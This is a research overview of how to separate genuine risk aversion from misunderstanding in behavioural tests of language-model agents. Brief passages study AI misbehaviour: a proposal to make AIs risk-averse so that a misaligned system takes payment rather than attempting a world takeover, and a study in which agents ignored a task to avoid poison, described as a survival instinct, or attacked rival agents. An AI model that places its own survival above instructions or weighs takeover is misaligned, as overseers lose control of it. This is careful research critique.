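# Telling risk aversion from task misunderstanding in behavioural tests of language-model agents

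## Why a cautious choice has more than one explanation

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses actions in a task, often over many steps, and sees their results. Researchers test how such agents act when outcomes are uncertain, mostly with methods from experimental economics in which the agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one. An agent that keeps picking the safe option may be risk-averse, or it may have misunderstood the task, and its choices can look the same in both cases.

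The problem appears even in a single small choice, such as when an agent takes $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

### Measuring risk aversion

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the gamble that is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, so by taking the sure $40 the agent has given up $10 on average in return for certainty. Risk aversion is a preference for a surer outcome over a gamble with a higher expected value. A risk-neutral agent goes by expected value alone and would turn down the $40. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's slightly different definition in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, a person who prefers a sure $50 to this coin flip is already risk-averse. The two definitions rarely give different results in practice, since someone who strictly prefers the $50 will usually settle for a little less as well.

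Risk aversion varies in degree. An agent that would take even $5 over the coin flip is far more cautious than one that would accept no less than $40. The usual measure is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. Subtracting it from the expected value gives the risk premium, the amount the agent would give up, on average, to avoid the risk. The premium goes back to the statistician John Pratt, who related it to the shape of a person's utility function for money in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964).

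A utility function assigns a number to each amount of money, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use a form called constant absolute risk aversion:

u(x) = −exp(−ax)

Here x is an amount in dollars and a sets how averse the agent is. As a approaches zero the agent becomes risk-neutral. The numbers come out negative, which does no harm, since adding the same constant to all of them would change no choice. What matters is how the gaps between them compare, and with this formula each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X follows from asking which sure amount has the same utility as the gamble has on average:

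CE(X) = −(1/a) ln E[exp(−aX)]

With a = 0.01 per dollar, the coin flip works out like this:

E[exp(−0.01X)] = 0.5 × exp(−1) + 0.5 × exp(0) ≈ 0.684

CE = −100 × ln(0.684) ≈ $38

The risk premium is therefore about $12. This agent takes the sure $40, and would still take $39, but it would gamble rather than accept $37. Its risk aversion is called "constant" because adding the same sum to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same positive factor and so changes no choice. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to know how much money the agent thinks it already has.

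A risk-neutral agent that misreads the winning chance as 30% would also take the $40, because it would value the gamble at only 0.3 × $100 = $30. Any believed chance below 40% would lead to the same choice.

Offering this agent a series of sure amounts does not expose the mistake. It would switch from the gamble to the sure money at $30, and an evaluator who assumed it had understood the odds would fit a coefficient of about 0.018, nearly twice that of the agent that is actually risk-averse. Misreading the odds can also hide risk aversion. An agent with a = 0.01 that misreads the winning chance as 70% has a certainty equivalent of about $58, above the gamble's true expected value, so it appears to seek risk.

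### What a choice depends on

A misread probability is only one of the ways to arrive at the $40. Between the task description and the recorded answer, at least six things can decide the outcome:

- The agent's reading of the actions. A misreading is a false belief about what an action does. The agent may have the odds wrong, or it may suppose that the gamble costs something to enter.
- Its record of the state. In a game of many rounds, it may think that it is down to its last few dollars and that a loss would end the game, when neither is so.
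- Its calculation. It may have read $100 and 50% correctly and still have got the average wrong.
- Its goal. An agent that thinks the task is to finish with at least $40 should take the $40, since this reaches the target for certain and the gamble does so half the time. Set the target at $60 and the same agent should gamble.
- Its preference between sure and risky payoffs, which is what the test was for.
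- The answer format. Perhaps the agent tends to pick whichever option comes first, and the sure money came first.

Format effects can be large even in recent models. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and sure amounts from 5 to 15. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven sure amounts together or one at a time, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not change. On a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens, a shift of 1.5 is large enough to make a risk-neutral agent look mildly risk-averse.

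Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, argue that ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish a model that misreads risk from one that prefers it, so they measured perceived risk separately from the final choice. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through wind and obstacles, assigning urgency levels to patients, and allocating an investment portfolio. In each task, the participant first reported how dangerous the situation was and then picked an action on a scale from cautious to aggressive. The researchers treat risk attitude as the mapping from the reported danger to the action.

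Qwen3-Max gave widely varying danger reports when it saw identical drone scenes repeatedly, with a standard deviation of about half their mean. But it always chose the same kind of action for similar reports. The variation therefore arose in its assessment of danger, though someone looking only at its actions could have attributed it to an erratic attitude to risk. Grok 4 chose less consistently in the patient task, where its most common choice for a given level of reported danger accounted for only 66% of trials.

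Still, the method covers only part of the list above. Asking an agent how risky things look is useful, but it doesn't show whether the agent understands its options. A model can judge the danger correctly but be wrong about what the "cautious" action does, and that error would be counted as part of its fitted attitude. Sun and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the decision categories may affect how strongly models respond to danger.

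### Why the choice alone cannot identify the preference

A formal result suggests that collecting more data would not settle which explanation is correct. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) splits a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and lapses. The behaviour, or policy π, is then p(R). Many different pairs of R and p produce the same π. For instance, an agent that wants money and always picks the best option for getting it behaves exactly like an agent that wants to be poor and always picks the worst option for becoming so.

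The setting assumes that the observer already knows the policy completely, so the ambiguity does not come from small samples. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses this in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as H(R, p) > H(π). The reward R and planner p are together more uncertain than the policy π, so some uncertainty about them remains even when the policy is known. The paper also assumes that anyone who knows both the policy and the planner can work out the reward. This assumption is more useful to an evaluator, who wrote the rules of the task and can question the agent about them. Evidence about what the agent understood and how it calculated is evidence about the planner, and ruling out a wrong planner also rules out the false preference it would imply.

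Economists came to a similar view about people. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, writes that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and recommends measuring expectations directly, as subjective probabilities, instead of assuming them. In the $40 example, that would mean asking the agent what it thinks the chance of winning is. An answer of 30% would explain the cautious choice without risk aversion.

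In a laboratory experiment with human subjects, reported in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) measured a preference that they already knew. Subjects named a price for an item under a standard procedure in which the best offer was $2, whatever else happened. According to *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, a reply to their work, 83% of subjects missed that price by more than five cents, and 69% still did after feedback and repetition. The offers tended to be too high, and they shifted with the range of prices that might come up. Someone who took these offers at face value would conclude that the subjects had odd, context-dependent valuations. Cason and Plott conclude that some subjects had misunderstood what kind of game they were in, and that such mistakes can look like unusual preferences.

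Researchers disagree about how much misunderstanding can explain. The reply, as its title indicates, denies that misconceptions of the game account for the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. This seems a fair warning against attributing every strange choice to a possible misunderstanding. Attributing an agent's caution to confusion requires evidence of the confusion.

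### Little use for more money

Even an agent that understands the task can take the $40 for different reasons. Buchak describes two people who both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice values the second $50 less than the first, because she needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob values both equally, but he considers the gamble as a whole and would rather be certain of $50 than risk ending up with nothing.

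Standard expected utility theory cannot express the difference. If either of them prefers the $50, the theory implies that u($50) − u($0) is greater than u($100) − u($50), meaning that the first $50 is worth more to them than the second. It therefore equates risk aversion with diminishing marginal utility. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2019) retells a story by Bengt Hansson that illustrates the problem. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of and refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst calls him risk-averse. The gambler says this is nonsense, because he is used to taking risks and a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him.

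One way to separate the two explanations is to change what the money can buy. If the bus ticket cost $100, Alice would have a reason to flip the coin, but Bob's reason for refusing would not change. Researchers have largely not done this with language models. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a model's attitude to risk from its use for the good on offer. They point out, however, that if a model maximises the expected amount of a good, and nothing suggests that the good becomes more valuable as it accumulates, this is strong evidence of risk neutrality, while cautious choices are harder to interpret.

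"Preference" here means a stable disposition to choose in a certain way, with no claim that the agent feels or experiences anything. Sun and colleagues define risk attitude similarly, though they also write of models' "risk personalities", which goes further than choices can show. Stability matters in a test because a disposition that reverses when the options swap places is hardly an attitude to risk. Some decision theorists treat utility as only a compact description of choices already made. Stefánsson and Bradley object that people usually want to explain choices as well as describe them. An evaluator who has to predict what the agent will do in other settings also wants to explain its choices.

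### What hangs on the difference

If an agent chooses cautiously because it misread a rule, its caution is not a preference that could carry over to deployment. The misreading depends on the agent and on how the task is described, so better wording may correct it. In deployment, where the instructions and tools differ, it may disappear or give way to a different misreading that makes the agent reckless. A preference for caution should carry over, but whether it does is partly an empirical question, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it behaves as an agent.

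One proposal depends on interpreting cautious choices correctly. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that AI companies should try to make their systems risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, as insurance in case a system turns out to have goals that its developers did not intend. Suppose such a system sees a 50% chance of successfully taking over the world and expects to be left with nothing if it fails. If it is risk-neutral, it will not cooperate for less than half of the universe's resources. With constant absolute risk aversion at a = 0.01, it will cooperate for about $394, even if it puts the chance of being paid at only 51%, because its utility has an upper limit and $394 already brings it close to that limit.

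The degree of risk aversion matters as well as the direction. A system with a risk-aversion coefficient of a = 0.01 would cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 rather than take a 99% chance of stealing $10, but at a = 0.1 it is too risk-averse and would steal. A system with a = 0.000001 is close to neutral over gambles of around $1,000, so the $40 choice would not reveal its risk aversion, but an offer of roughly $3.94 million would still keep it from rebelling.

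Thornley and MacAskill also consider how training of this kind would change a system that wants only paperclips, values each as much as the last, and knows that every extra dollar buys one more. If training makes it act risk-aversely with money, then it has come to want something else, or it now has false beliefs about what money can do, or it no longer chooses what it thinks serves its goals. They expect the change to be in what it wants, because a mistaken or irrational system would do badly elsewhere in training. They call this a conjecture, and an evaluation has to supply evidence on it. They recommend a benchmark for risk aversion, and they note that training on lotteries is accurate only where the trainers know what probabilities the system assigns to the outcomes. Testing has the same limitation. A risk-neutral system that misreads the odds on a menu of small gambles could pass as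 safely risk-averse, but later judge its chances of a takeover accurately.

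## Errors that look like caution or boldness

An agent that misreads the odds can look risk-averse, as in the $40 example. Several other errors have the same effect, and others make an agent look bold.

| Error | What the agent gets wrong | Which way it pushes | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label read by its everyday meaning | It assumes that "hold", "safe" or "defend" describes what the action does | Towards whatever the word suggests, often caution | Choices change when the evaluator renames the action |
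| Fabricated game fact | It believes in a rule, penalty or pattern that the task does not contain | An invented penalty favours caution, an invented winning pattern boldness | A claim in its reasoning with no basis in the prompt or the game log |
| Lost state | It is wrong about its balance, its position or what has already happened | Either way | Actions that would suit an earlier or imaginary situation |
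| Wrong calculation | It has the right numbers but combines or compares them wrongly | Either way | Choices change when the evaluator supplies the correct result |
| Favoured letter or position | It gives the payoffs too little weight | Towards whichever action has the favoured letter or place | Choices stay with the letter or place when the payoffs swap |

### Invented facts and lost states

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, studied such errors in agents that browse websites, write code and message colleagues. They call an action hallucinated if it rests on information that the agent made up or misperceived. They distinguish three kinds, according to what the action contradicts:

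- the task instructions, as when an agent acts on a wish that the user never expressed
- the history of the interaction, as when it repeats a step that it has already completed
- the current observation, as when it clicks a button that is not on the page

In one test case, a simulated colleague asks the agent which department organised a meeting. Nothing in the agent's context answers this. DeepSeek-chat replied anyway: "The meeting was organized by the Engineering department." Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user. In a game, an agent that fills gaps as DeepSeek-chat did could invent a penalty for losing or a bonus for playing on, then respond sensibly to a rule that does not exist.

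In another case, an agent had to message two employees, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open the chat with Mark, but the click failed and Mike's chat stayed open. The agent assumed it had switched chats and sent Mark's password to Mike. Someone who saw only the message might conclude that the agent was reckless with confidential data, but it had lost track of which chat was open. This kind of error can occur even when an agent knows the rules. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, found that strong recall of a game's rules can coexist with weak tracking of its state.

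Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents hallucinate by freezing the agent's context just before a decision where errors were likely and asking each model for the next action. Another language model judged the answers. GPT-4o hallucinated in 33.9% of these situations and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 29.0%. Both are older models, and the researchers had picked situations in which agents tend to fail, so these rates do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary work. The judge also agreed with human annotators on only about 76% of a sample.

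When the goal was impossible, some agents neither invented a missing button nor reported the problem, but just kept searching. Zhang and colleagues classify these actions as incomplete, rather than faithful or hallucinated. In a test of risk attitudes, an agent that kept searching like this could easily look hesitant.

These categories of hallucinated action leave out mistakes in reasoning. If an agent reads every number correctly but averages them wrongly, its action is wrong but not hallucinated, so an evaluator has to check the arithmetic separately.

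### Words, letters and positions

*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) includes a short example of a model getting the payoffs wrong. The game was Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they get 5 points each, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Hunting the hare guarantees at least 2 points. The prompt called the actions only A and B, and the researchers swapped which letter stood for which animal.

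When B was the hare, the model chose B and correctly called it the safer choice. When B was the stag, the model chose B again and called it "safer", while noting in the same sentence that the worst case was 0 points. Its explanations sounded cautious both times, but its choice was cautious the first time and bold the second. The contradiction between "safer" and a worst case of 0 points reveals the error.

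Many of the choices followed the order in which the prompt listed the actions. When asked to answer without reasoning, GPT-3.5 chose A in 67.1% of Stag Hunt trials when A came first, and never when B came first. GPT-4o tended to choose the second action, picking A 25.0% of the time when it came first and 73.9% when it came second. The researchers could see this bias because they varied the payoffs independently of the order. GPT-4o would have looked cautious if the hare had always come second, and bold if the stag had.

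Herr and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tended to pick the action that could give the two players the largest combined payoff. Earlier researchers had taken similar choices as a sign that language models are cooperative, but Herr and colleagues think the models were giving too much weight to the biggest number. Although these models are now mainly of historical interest, the lesson about interpreting a choice still applies.

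A and B have no everyday meaning, so none of this shows a model misled by an ordinary word. Clear transcripts of that error are hard to find, so this example is invented. An agent is playing Diplomacy, a board game in which all players write orders for their armies in secret and reveal them at the same time. It has armies in two neighbouring cities, and a rival is about to attack one of the cities with one army supported by another. The agent orders both its armies to hold and explains that holding will fortify the cities.

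In Diplomacy, "hold" only means "stay where you are". An army that holds without support defends with a strength of one, and the supported attack has a strength of two, so the city falls. The agent could have stopped the attack by ordering one army to support the other, which would have raised the defence to two. The supporting army would have stayed in place and defended its own city just as a holding one does. An evaluator who counts hold orders would record this agent as cautious, but a cautious player who knew the rules would have ordered the support.

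### Boldness at the slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues had six models play a simulated slot machine. Each game began with $100, and in every round the model could bet or stop. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the average loss was 10 cents per dollar bet. In half the games the stake was fixed at $10, and in the other half the model chose any stake from $5 up to its balance. The researchers also tested all 32 combinations of five optional prompt additions: an instruction to set itself a target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games with each combination under each staking rule, for a total of 3,200 games.

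With fixed stakes hardly any model went bankrupt, and the highest rate was 3.1%. When the models chose their own stakes, the rates were much higher:

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed stakes | Bankrupt, chosen stakes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

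A risk-neutral or risk-averse agent that knew the odds and had money as its only goal would stop at once. The models that kept betting therefore either were risk-seeking, made a mistake, or had a goal other than making the most money on average.

Some of the bankruptcies happened because the models didn't know the odds. The basic prompt gave neither the chance of winning nor the payout, so models had to guess whether the game was worth playing unless the prompt included the two additions that stated these facts. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that stated both facts led to somewhat fewer bankruptcies. With three additions, for instance, the rate was 27.7% instead of 35.9%. But models still often went bankrupt when they had both facts.

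The models may have failed to calculate the game's expected value or to act on the result. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues told them that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping immediately was best. With freely chosen stakes of up to $70, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% and Gemma's from 15% to zero, while LLaMA's fell only from 82% to 47%. This suggests that Gemini and Gemma had skipped or ignored the calculation, but it doesn't quite prove it, because telling a model that stopping is best is also a strong hint to stop.

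The models' replies expressed beliefs about patterns in a purely random game. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrote that a run of losses "suggests a potential cold streak". Such beliefs can make an agent either more cautious or bolder. A player who thinks the machine is cold has reason to bet less or leave, while one who thinks a win is overdue will want to bet more. To measure how common these beliefs were, the researchers searched the replies for words such as "pattern" and "streak", leaving out games whose prompts hinted at a hidden pattern. Four models used this language more often when they chose their own stakes, by 0.8 to 7.9 percentage points. Gemini and LLaMA, the two models that went bankrupt most, used it less often. Belief in patterns therefore poorly explains the boldest play in the study. The search was also crude, since it would count replies that denied there was any pattern.

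Talk of winning back losses was more widespread. It became more common in five of the six models when they could choose their stakes, and in all six when the prompt told them to set a target. A target can give an agent a reason to gamble even at bad odds, as the $60 target does in the $40 example. In a second game with a choice of investments, telling the four commercial models to set a target raised their bankruptcy rates by 16 to 33 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, already holding $200, wrote that it "would aim for a target of at least $500".

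The remaining explanation, a preference for risk, fits LLaMA's behaviour badly. When the stake was fixed at $70, LLaMA often declined to play, rarely bet again after a loss and went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it could change its stake every round, it always bet again after a first loss and went bankrupt in 85% of games, although its average stake was only about $31. An agent that favoured big gambles would have taken the $70 bets. In the investment game, LLaMA could choose among three gambles with the same average loss of 10% but different variability. Without a target, it picked the most variable one in about a fifth of its decisions. LLaMA seems to have had trouble stopping after a loss. Lee and colleagues compare this behaviour to the clinical signs of problem gambling, which describes it well enough but does not establish its cause.

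Some of the apparent boldness came from the scoring. In the investment game without a target, GPT-4o-mini appeared to choose the riskiest option in 44.6% of decisions and GPT-4.1-mini in 35.8%. Many of their replies reached the length limit before stating a decision, and the scoring program recorded the last option mentioned. Among GPT replies that stated a decision, about 5.5% chose the riskiest option. The menu for these models ran from the safest option to the riskiest, so a reply cut off late in its discussion of the options could have been scored as a risky choice.

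Scoring rules can produce false caution too. In the slot-machine game, the program recorded a decision to stop whenever it could not interpret GPT-4o-mini's reply. Pham and colleagues substitute a fallback action when a reply has the wrong format, and they mark the whole game as contaminated because the substituted action affects every later round.

### Treasure behind the poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, reported more dramatic caution. They put agents on a grid based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. Moving uses energy, and an agent that runs out dies. In one test, they told the agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. A poison zone lay in the way, and they warned in the prompt that an agent stepping into it "will die soon". The control condition had a safe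 path.

GPT-4o followed the instruction in 33.3% of runs with poison and in all runs without it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it in every run under both conditions. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put their own survival ahead of the task.

The safe path is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4o could find its way north and understood that it was supposed to, so the poison or the warning about it must have lowered its compliance. The same control undermines the result for GPT-4o-mini, which also complied in 33.3% of runs with poison but in only 50% on the safe path. It made many sideways and backward moves there too, although there was no poison. Masumori and Ikegami interpret such moves as deliberation before danger when poison is present, but in GPT-4o-mini they may have been a sign of poor navigation.

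The samples are probably very small. The paper does not state how many runs each model had, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six runs per condition. If so, GPT-4o complied in two of six runs with poison and in all six without it. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided).

GPT-4o might also have retreated because of how it interpreted "You will die soon", without any wish to survive. The phrase does not specify when death will come. An agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure has no reason to enter the poison, because it would die and still fail the task. It might then wander at the edge, like the agents with impossible goals in Zhang and colleagues' tests. An agent that expects to live long enough to collect the treasure can complete the task by walking in. Two agents that care only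 about the treasure could therefore behave in opposite ways if they interpret "soon" differently.

The progress figures do not show which reading was right. The three models that always complied had an average northward progress of 6.7 with poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path. The treasure may have been closer in the poison condition. But if the poison killed these agents on the way, GPT-4o was right to stay out, and the models that walked in either misjudged the danger or followed the instruction despite it. Asking each agent how many steps it expected to survive would have helped to separate these possibilities.

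Another experiment in the same paper tested the effect of adding one sentence to the prompt. Two agents started side by side with little energy and no food on the grid, and each could kill the other for its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. When the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" was added to the prompt, the rate fell to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 50% to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

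Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since they became rare once a sentence in the prompt told the model it was playing a game. But that sentence left the rules and payoffs unchanged, so it presumably changed the agent's idea of what it was supposed to do. The ordinary prompt also contained such cues. In an example from another of their experiments, the agent's status display lists its age as "steps survived" and names its descendants, which an agent could take for a score.

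The researchers did test milder phrases in place of "attack and kill" in preliminary runs and saw similar behaviour, but they do not report a comparable check on the poison warning. They leave open whether the behaviour shows "genuine goal formation or sophisticated pattern matching", though elsewhere in the paper they write of "genuine survival instincts" as if the question were settled.

### The turtle in Diplomacy

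Chan (2026), in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China. Most of the paper is about games in which one player consults the I Ching or Tarot cards before giving orders, but the claim about caution comes from the 11 games in which no player did. In those games, the agent playing the state of Han gave 228 orders, of which 44.3% were to hold and 45.2% to move. Most of the rest supported its own or another state's armies. Chan describes this as a "turtle" tendency, an innate bias towards defensive play.

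The figures are less one-sided than the name suggests, since Han moved slightly more often than it held. We can't call a 44.3% hold rate too cautious without knowing how often a good player would hold in the same positions. Han is the smallest and weakest state, starting with two armies, and it won none of the study's 61 games. A player with no realistic hope of winning may do well to hold, whatever its attitude to risk. Chan also reports that Han became more defensive, with moves falling from 54.2% of its orders early in the game to 37.5% late in the game, but we would expect that of a small state under growing pressure too.

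The prompt also encouraged caution. Before each set of orders, the agent had to answer "What is the greatest threat to your survival this round?" and then say which neighbours were likely to attack. The menu of possible orders listed "hold" first for each army. Han's agent also received lessons it had written after earlier games, so a mistaken belief about what works could have carried over between games.

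Han's support orders may be more informative than its hold orders. Its two starting cities are neighbours, so from the first round one army could have supported the other. Under the standard rules of Diplomacy, as in the invented example above, this protects at least as well as holding with both. Yet only 6.6% of Han's orders supported its own armies. A very cautious player who understood the rules would probably use such support often, at least while it still had two armies side by side. The agent may have misunderstood what holding does, but it is also possible that its armies were rarely next to each other or that no attack seemed likely. Chan has withheld the full game archives, so it is difficult for others to use the agent's reasoning to tell which explanation is right.

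Chan ran one experiment without the memories and the other players. The agent faced 40 board positions from real games, eight times under each of three prompts. The oracles made no significant difference to how often it held. This result is evidence of how the oracles affect a single decision. It does not show why the agent held, because the comparison prompt was the one that contained the question about threats to survival.

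Chan concedes that the control prompt is itself a "strategic scaffold", not a neutral baseline, and that the turtle tendency may be specific to Claude, the only model tested. Chan does not discuss whether the agent understood what "hold" does. The games show only that one model, playing a weak state and prompted to think about threats, held its armies in place a little less than half the time.

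## Testing comprehension before interpreting play

A comprehension test asks questions with known answers about a task's rules, state and payoffs, such as what "hold" does in Diplomacy. The evaluator asks these questions separately from the choices under study. Pham and colleagues treat an agent's play as informed strategy only if the agent passes such a test.

### The AI development race

Their game comes from an experiment with people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants act as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points in the round itself:

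| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it ends after each round with probability 0.2, which makes nine rounds on average. The company that is further ahead wins a prize of 100 points, or each gets 50 if they tie. But a company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds:

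chance of setback = maximum risk × (Unsafe choices ÷ rounds played)

The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition. A company that finishes behind faces no setback and keeps its points from the rounds.

An agent can choose Safe out of caution or because it has lost count. Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and four rounds have passed. The agent has played Unsafe twice, has 6.4 points and leads by 5 steps to 4.5. It expects its rival to play Unsafe in the fifth round and the race to end there. If the agent plays Safe, it ties with its rival, and its expected payoff is 0.76 × 57 ≈ 43 points. If it plays Unsafe, it wins outright, and its expected payoff is 0.64 × 108.4 ≈ 69 points. A risk-neutral agent should therefore play Unsafe.

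Suppose the same agent miscounts its rival's progress as 4 steps. It thinks Safe would also win outright, with a smaller chance of a setback, and values Safe at 0.76 × 107 ≈ 81 points. It therefore plays Safe, so a counting error of half a step makes a risk-neutral agent look risk-averse.

### Checking the game first

Before testing the agent, the evaluator has to test the program that runs the game, because its output serves as the answer key. Fernández Domingos and Han, for example, told their participants that the race would last ten rounds on average, and noticed only while analysing the data that their rule gives an average of nine. The error was probably harmless, but an evaluator who took the answer key from those instructions would have marked nine, the correct answer, as wrong.

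The random draws need checking too. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining money with a stated probability. The program used the same ten random draws in every condition, and all of them were below 0.47, so every group that missed the target at a stated risk of 50% or more suffered the disaster. In the main set of games, 143 groups missed the target and 96 of them suffered the disaster, compared with about 69 expected from the stated risks.

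This did not affect play, because the agents never saw the draws and the researchers calculated payoffs from the stated probabilities instead. But if agents saw such outcomes and played again, they would have good reason to think the risk was higher than stated and to become more cautious.

In a small game, the evaluator can also check the answer key by brute force. Huynh and colleagues confirmed the best replies to their scripted opponents by trying all 59,049 possible sequences of a player's ten moves.

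### Six kinds of question

Pham and colleagues wrote 41 questions of six kinds and collected 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The percentages in this table are the model's accuracy on those questions. The examples are invented and use the race position above.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule recall | How far does Unsafe move a company? | 1.5 steps | 97.4% |
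| One-step payoff | What does the agent earn in a round if it plays Safe and its rival plays Unsafe? | 0.6 points | 100% |
| Current state | How far ahead is the agent after these four rounds? | 0.5 steps | 37.0% |
| Next state | Who leads if the agent now plays Safe and its rival plays Unsafe? | Neither, both have 6 steps | 22.2% |
| Final scoring | The race then ends without a setback. What is the agent's total? | 57 points | 53.3% |
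| Expected payoff | What is the agent's average total, allowing for the chance of a setback? | 43.3 points | 16.7% |

This model would have passed a quiz on only the rules and one-round payoffs with almost full marks. To answer such questions, a model only has to find the right number in the prompt. The other four kinds of question require it to apply the rules to what has happened so far, as it must when it plays. The model's overall accuracy was 59.1%, but including more rule questions would have raised it, so it is better to report accuracy for each kind separately. Even those figures are based on only about seven distinct questions per kind on average.

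The researchers also reversed the order of the possible answers in seven pairs of questions, which never changed the model's answer. Rewording the question changed the answer in 12 of 41 pairs, but only three of those changes were between a right answer and a wrong one, all on questions about the current state or the final score. An agent that gives two different wrong answers to the same question is probably guessing, whereas one that repeats the same wrong answer may hold a stable false belief that could explain its choices.

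In another variation, the researchers showed the model a verified calculator result. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 75.6%, so arithmetic accounted for many of the errors but not all.

Only 32.1% of the answers followed the required one-line format, although a program could extract a value from every one. If the researchers had marked badly formatted answers as wrong, the model could not have scored above 32.1%, which would have hidden how well it knew the rules. *LLM CHESS* (2025) makes a similar distinction in actual play. It found that 62.1% of the models' mistakes were replies in which the program could not identify an action, and only 37.9% were illegal moves. An illegal move can indicate that the model misread the rules or the board, while an unreadable reply is weak evidence of either.

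Sometimes a model gets a comprehension question wrong because of a fault in the question. Huynh and colleagues asked models how much money they would have on average if they contributed nothing in every round and the group missed its target. At a 10% risk, the intended answer was 36 of the original 40 units, but in the fifth round Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly calculated from the money it still had. With 32 units left, that gives about 29, which is a reasonable answer to a slightly different question. The researchers left this question out of their main results.

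### Audits of newer models

Pham and colleagues also compare how seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5, play the race, but they report an audit of only the small Qwen model. Qwen's low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the newer models understood the game.

The closest comparable audit is the one by Huynh and colleagues, who tested five models in 150 of their shared-pool games. All 3,600 answers to rule questions were correct. The researchers then asked which of two plans gives more money on average. In the first plan, the player contributes 2 units every round, the group reaches its target, and the player keeps 20 units for certain. In the second, the player contributes nothing, the group misses its target, and the player keeps 40 units unless the disaster strikes. The second plan is better at a 10% risk, the plans are equal at 50%, and the first is better at 90%. Accuracy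 varied widely:

| Model | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 77% | 40% | 20% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

All 90 times, Qwen3-235B answered that contributing nothing was better. That answer is correct at 10% risk, so the model would have received full marks on a test that used only that risk level. An evaluator should therefore include cases where the right answer changes.

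Models that know the rules can also struggle to keep count. *Indirect tipping* (2026) tested Phi, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models on a repeated game. All four were at least 99% accurate on which actions were allowed. But when asked how often a player had chosen a given action, Phi was right 97% of the time, Qwen 76%, DeepSeek 93% and Llama 68%.

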